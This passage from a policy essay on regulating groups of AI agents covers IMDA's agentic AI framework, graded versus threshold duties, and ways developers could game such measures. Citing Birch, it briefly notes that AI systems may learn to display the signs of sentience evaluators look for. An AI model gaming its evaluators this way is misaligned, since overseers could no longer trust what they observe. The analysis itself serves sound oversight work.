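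IMDA keeps responsibility with people and asks organisations to divide it clearly among themselves, their suppliers and others involved. Conventus Law's *Singapore Introduces New Model AI Governance Framework For Agentic AI* explains that the framework is voluntary, but organisations remain legally accountable for what their agents do. This matches the rule's two verdicts, which are to monitor the group as one unit and not to shift blame to it.

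IMDA's definition works less well for an open network, such as the travel, airline and bank agents that belong to different firms. No single firm deploys the network, and IMDA notes that outcomes are harder to test and anticipate when agents cross organisational boundaries. IMDA's advice can also create the kind of group it warns about. In a case study of OpenClaw, an open-source AI assistant, IMDA recommends several agents with narrow roles instead of one with unrestricted access. This limits the damage any single agent can do, but the agents may interact in unexpected ways.

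List's *Group agency and artificial intelligence* (2021) suggests that regulators should permit autonomous systems in high-stakes uses only if the systems function as moral agents, or somebody else has taken on the liability, or both. If a person or company has already agreed to pay for the damage, a victim doesn't need to know whether the system was an agent.

### Labels, graded duties and gaming

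We could attach duties that grow with the risk instead of applying a yes-or-no label. One of IMDA's case studies shows how this can work for a single agent. Dayos, a company that automates office work, set limits on its software without having to decide how much of an agent it was. It scored each type of internal IT request by how bad a mistake would be, whether anyone could undo it, and whether a person could realistically check each step. For about 60% of requests, such as password resets, the agent acts without an engineer and a reviewer audits a sample. For another 30%, it suggests a fix that an engineer must approve. It doesn't handle the remaining 10%, which include security changes.

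Birch makes a similar recommendation for patients with prolonged disorders of consciousness. Doctors have traditionally distinguished a vegetative state from a minimally conscious one, but they often misdiagnose patients, and decisions about ending treatment can depend on the diagnosis. He wants them to drop these labels and use a detailed profile of each patient.

Labels are still useful because they are easy to apply and give people notice of their duties, and they can be combined with profiles. In *Dimensional welfare beyond pain*, Lane and Clayton (2026) propose using threshold criteria to establish that an animal's welfare is at stake, and a profile of its experience to find out what is at stake. A collective that meets a low threshold could be given a joint test, and its integration, autonomy and persistence could then determine how much further supervision it needs. A low threshold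 will produce false positives, which are also a concern with animals. *Defending and refining the Birch et al. (2021) precautionary framework* keeps a threshold for invertebrates but suggests changes to reduce false positives.

A label with a sharp threshold also gives developers a reason to game the measure. Suppose joint testing costs $60,000 and the law requires it for groups whose members follow a shared plan in at least 60% of their decisions. A developer whose group scores 61% can save $60,000 by lowering the score to 59%, which makes the group hardly any safer. If developers had to spend $1,000 on testing for each percentage point, the same change would save only $2,000. Graded duties therefore weaken the incentive to game the measure but don't remove it.

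Developers can also change how a group looks without changing how it works. They might delete the shared plan and copy it into each instance's prompt, so that an inspector finds no common file. Birch warns that AI systems, or their designers, may learn which signs of sentience people look for and produce them, even without meaning to. He recommends discounting any sign we have reason to think somebody has gamed. Messages in which instances write "we" and "our plan" are therefore weak evidence of a group agent, since the instances may have picked up the phrases from their training data. Pausing one instance and watching whether the others take over its work is a test that is harder to fake.

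A developer who wants to avoid joint tests has reason to make a group agent look like an aggregate, while one who wants to avoid blame has reason to make an aggregate look like a group agent, perhaps by adding a voting rule that never changes anything. Regulators can make both harder by requiring developers to use the same factual record for every purpose, showing who can change the plan, which instances follow it and what happens when one of them stops. A developer could still argue that the facts justify joint testing but not shifting blame to the collective, though it couldn't give the safety inspector and the court different descriptions of it.
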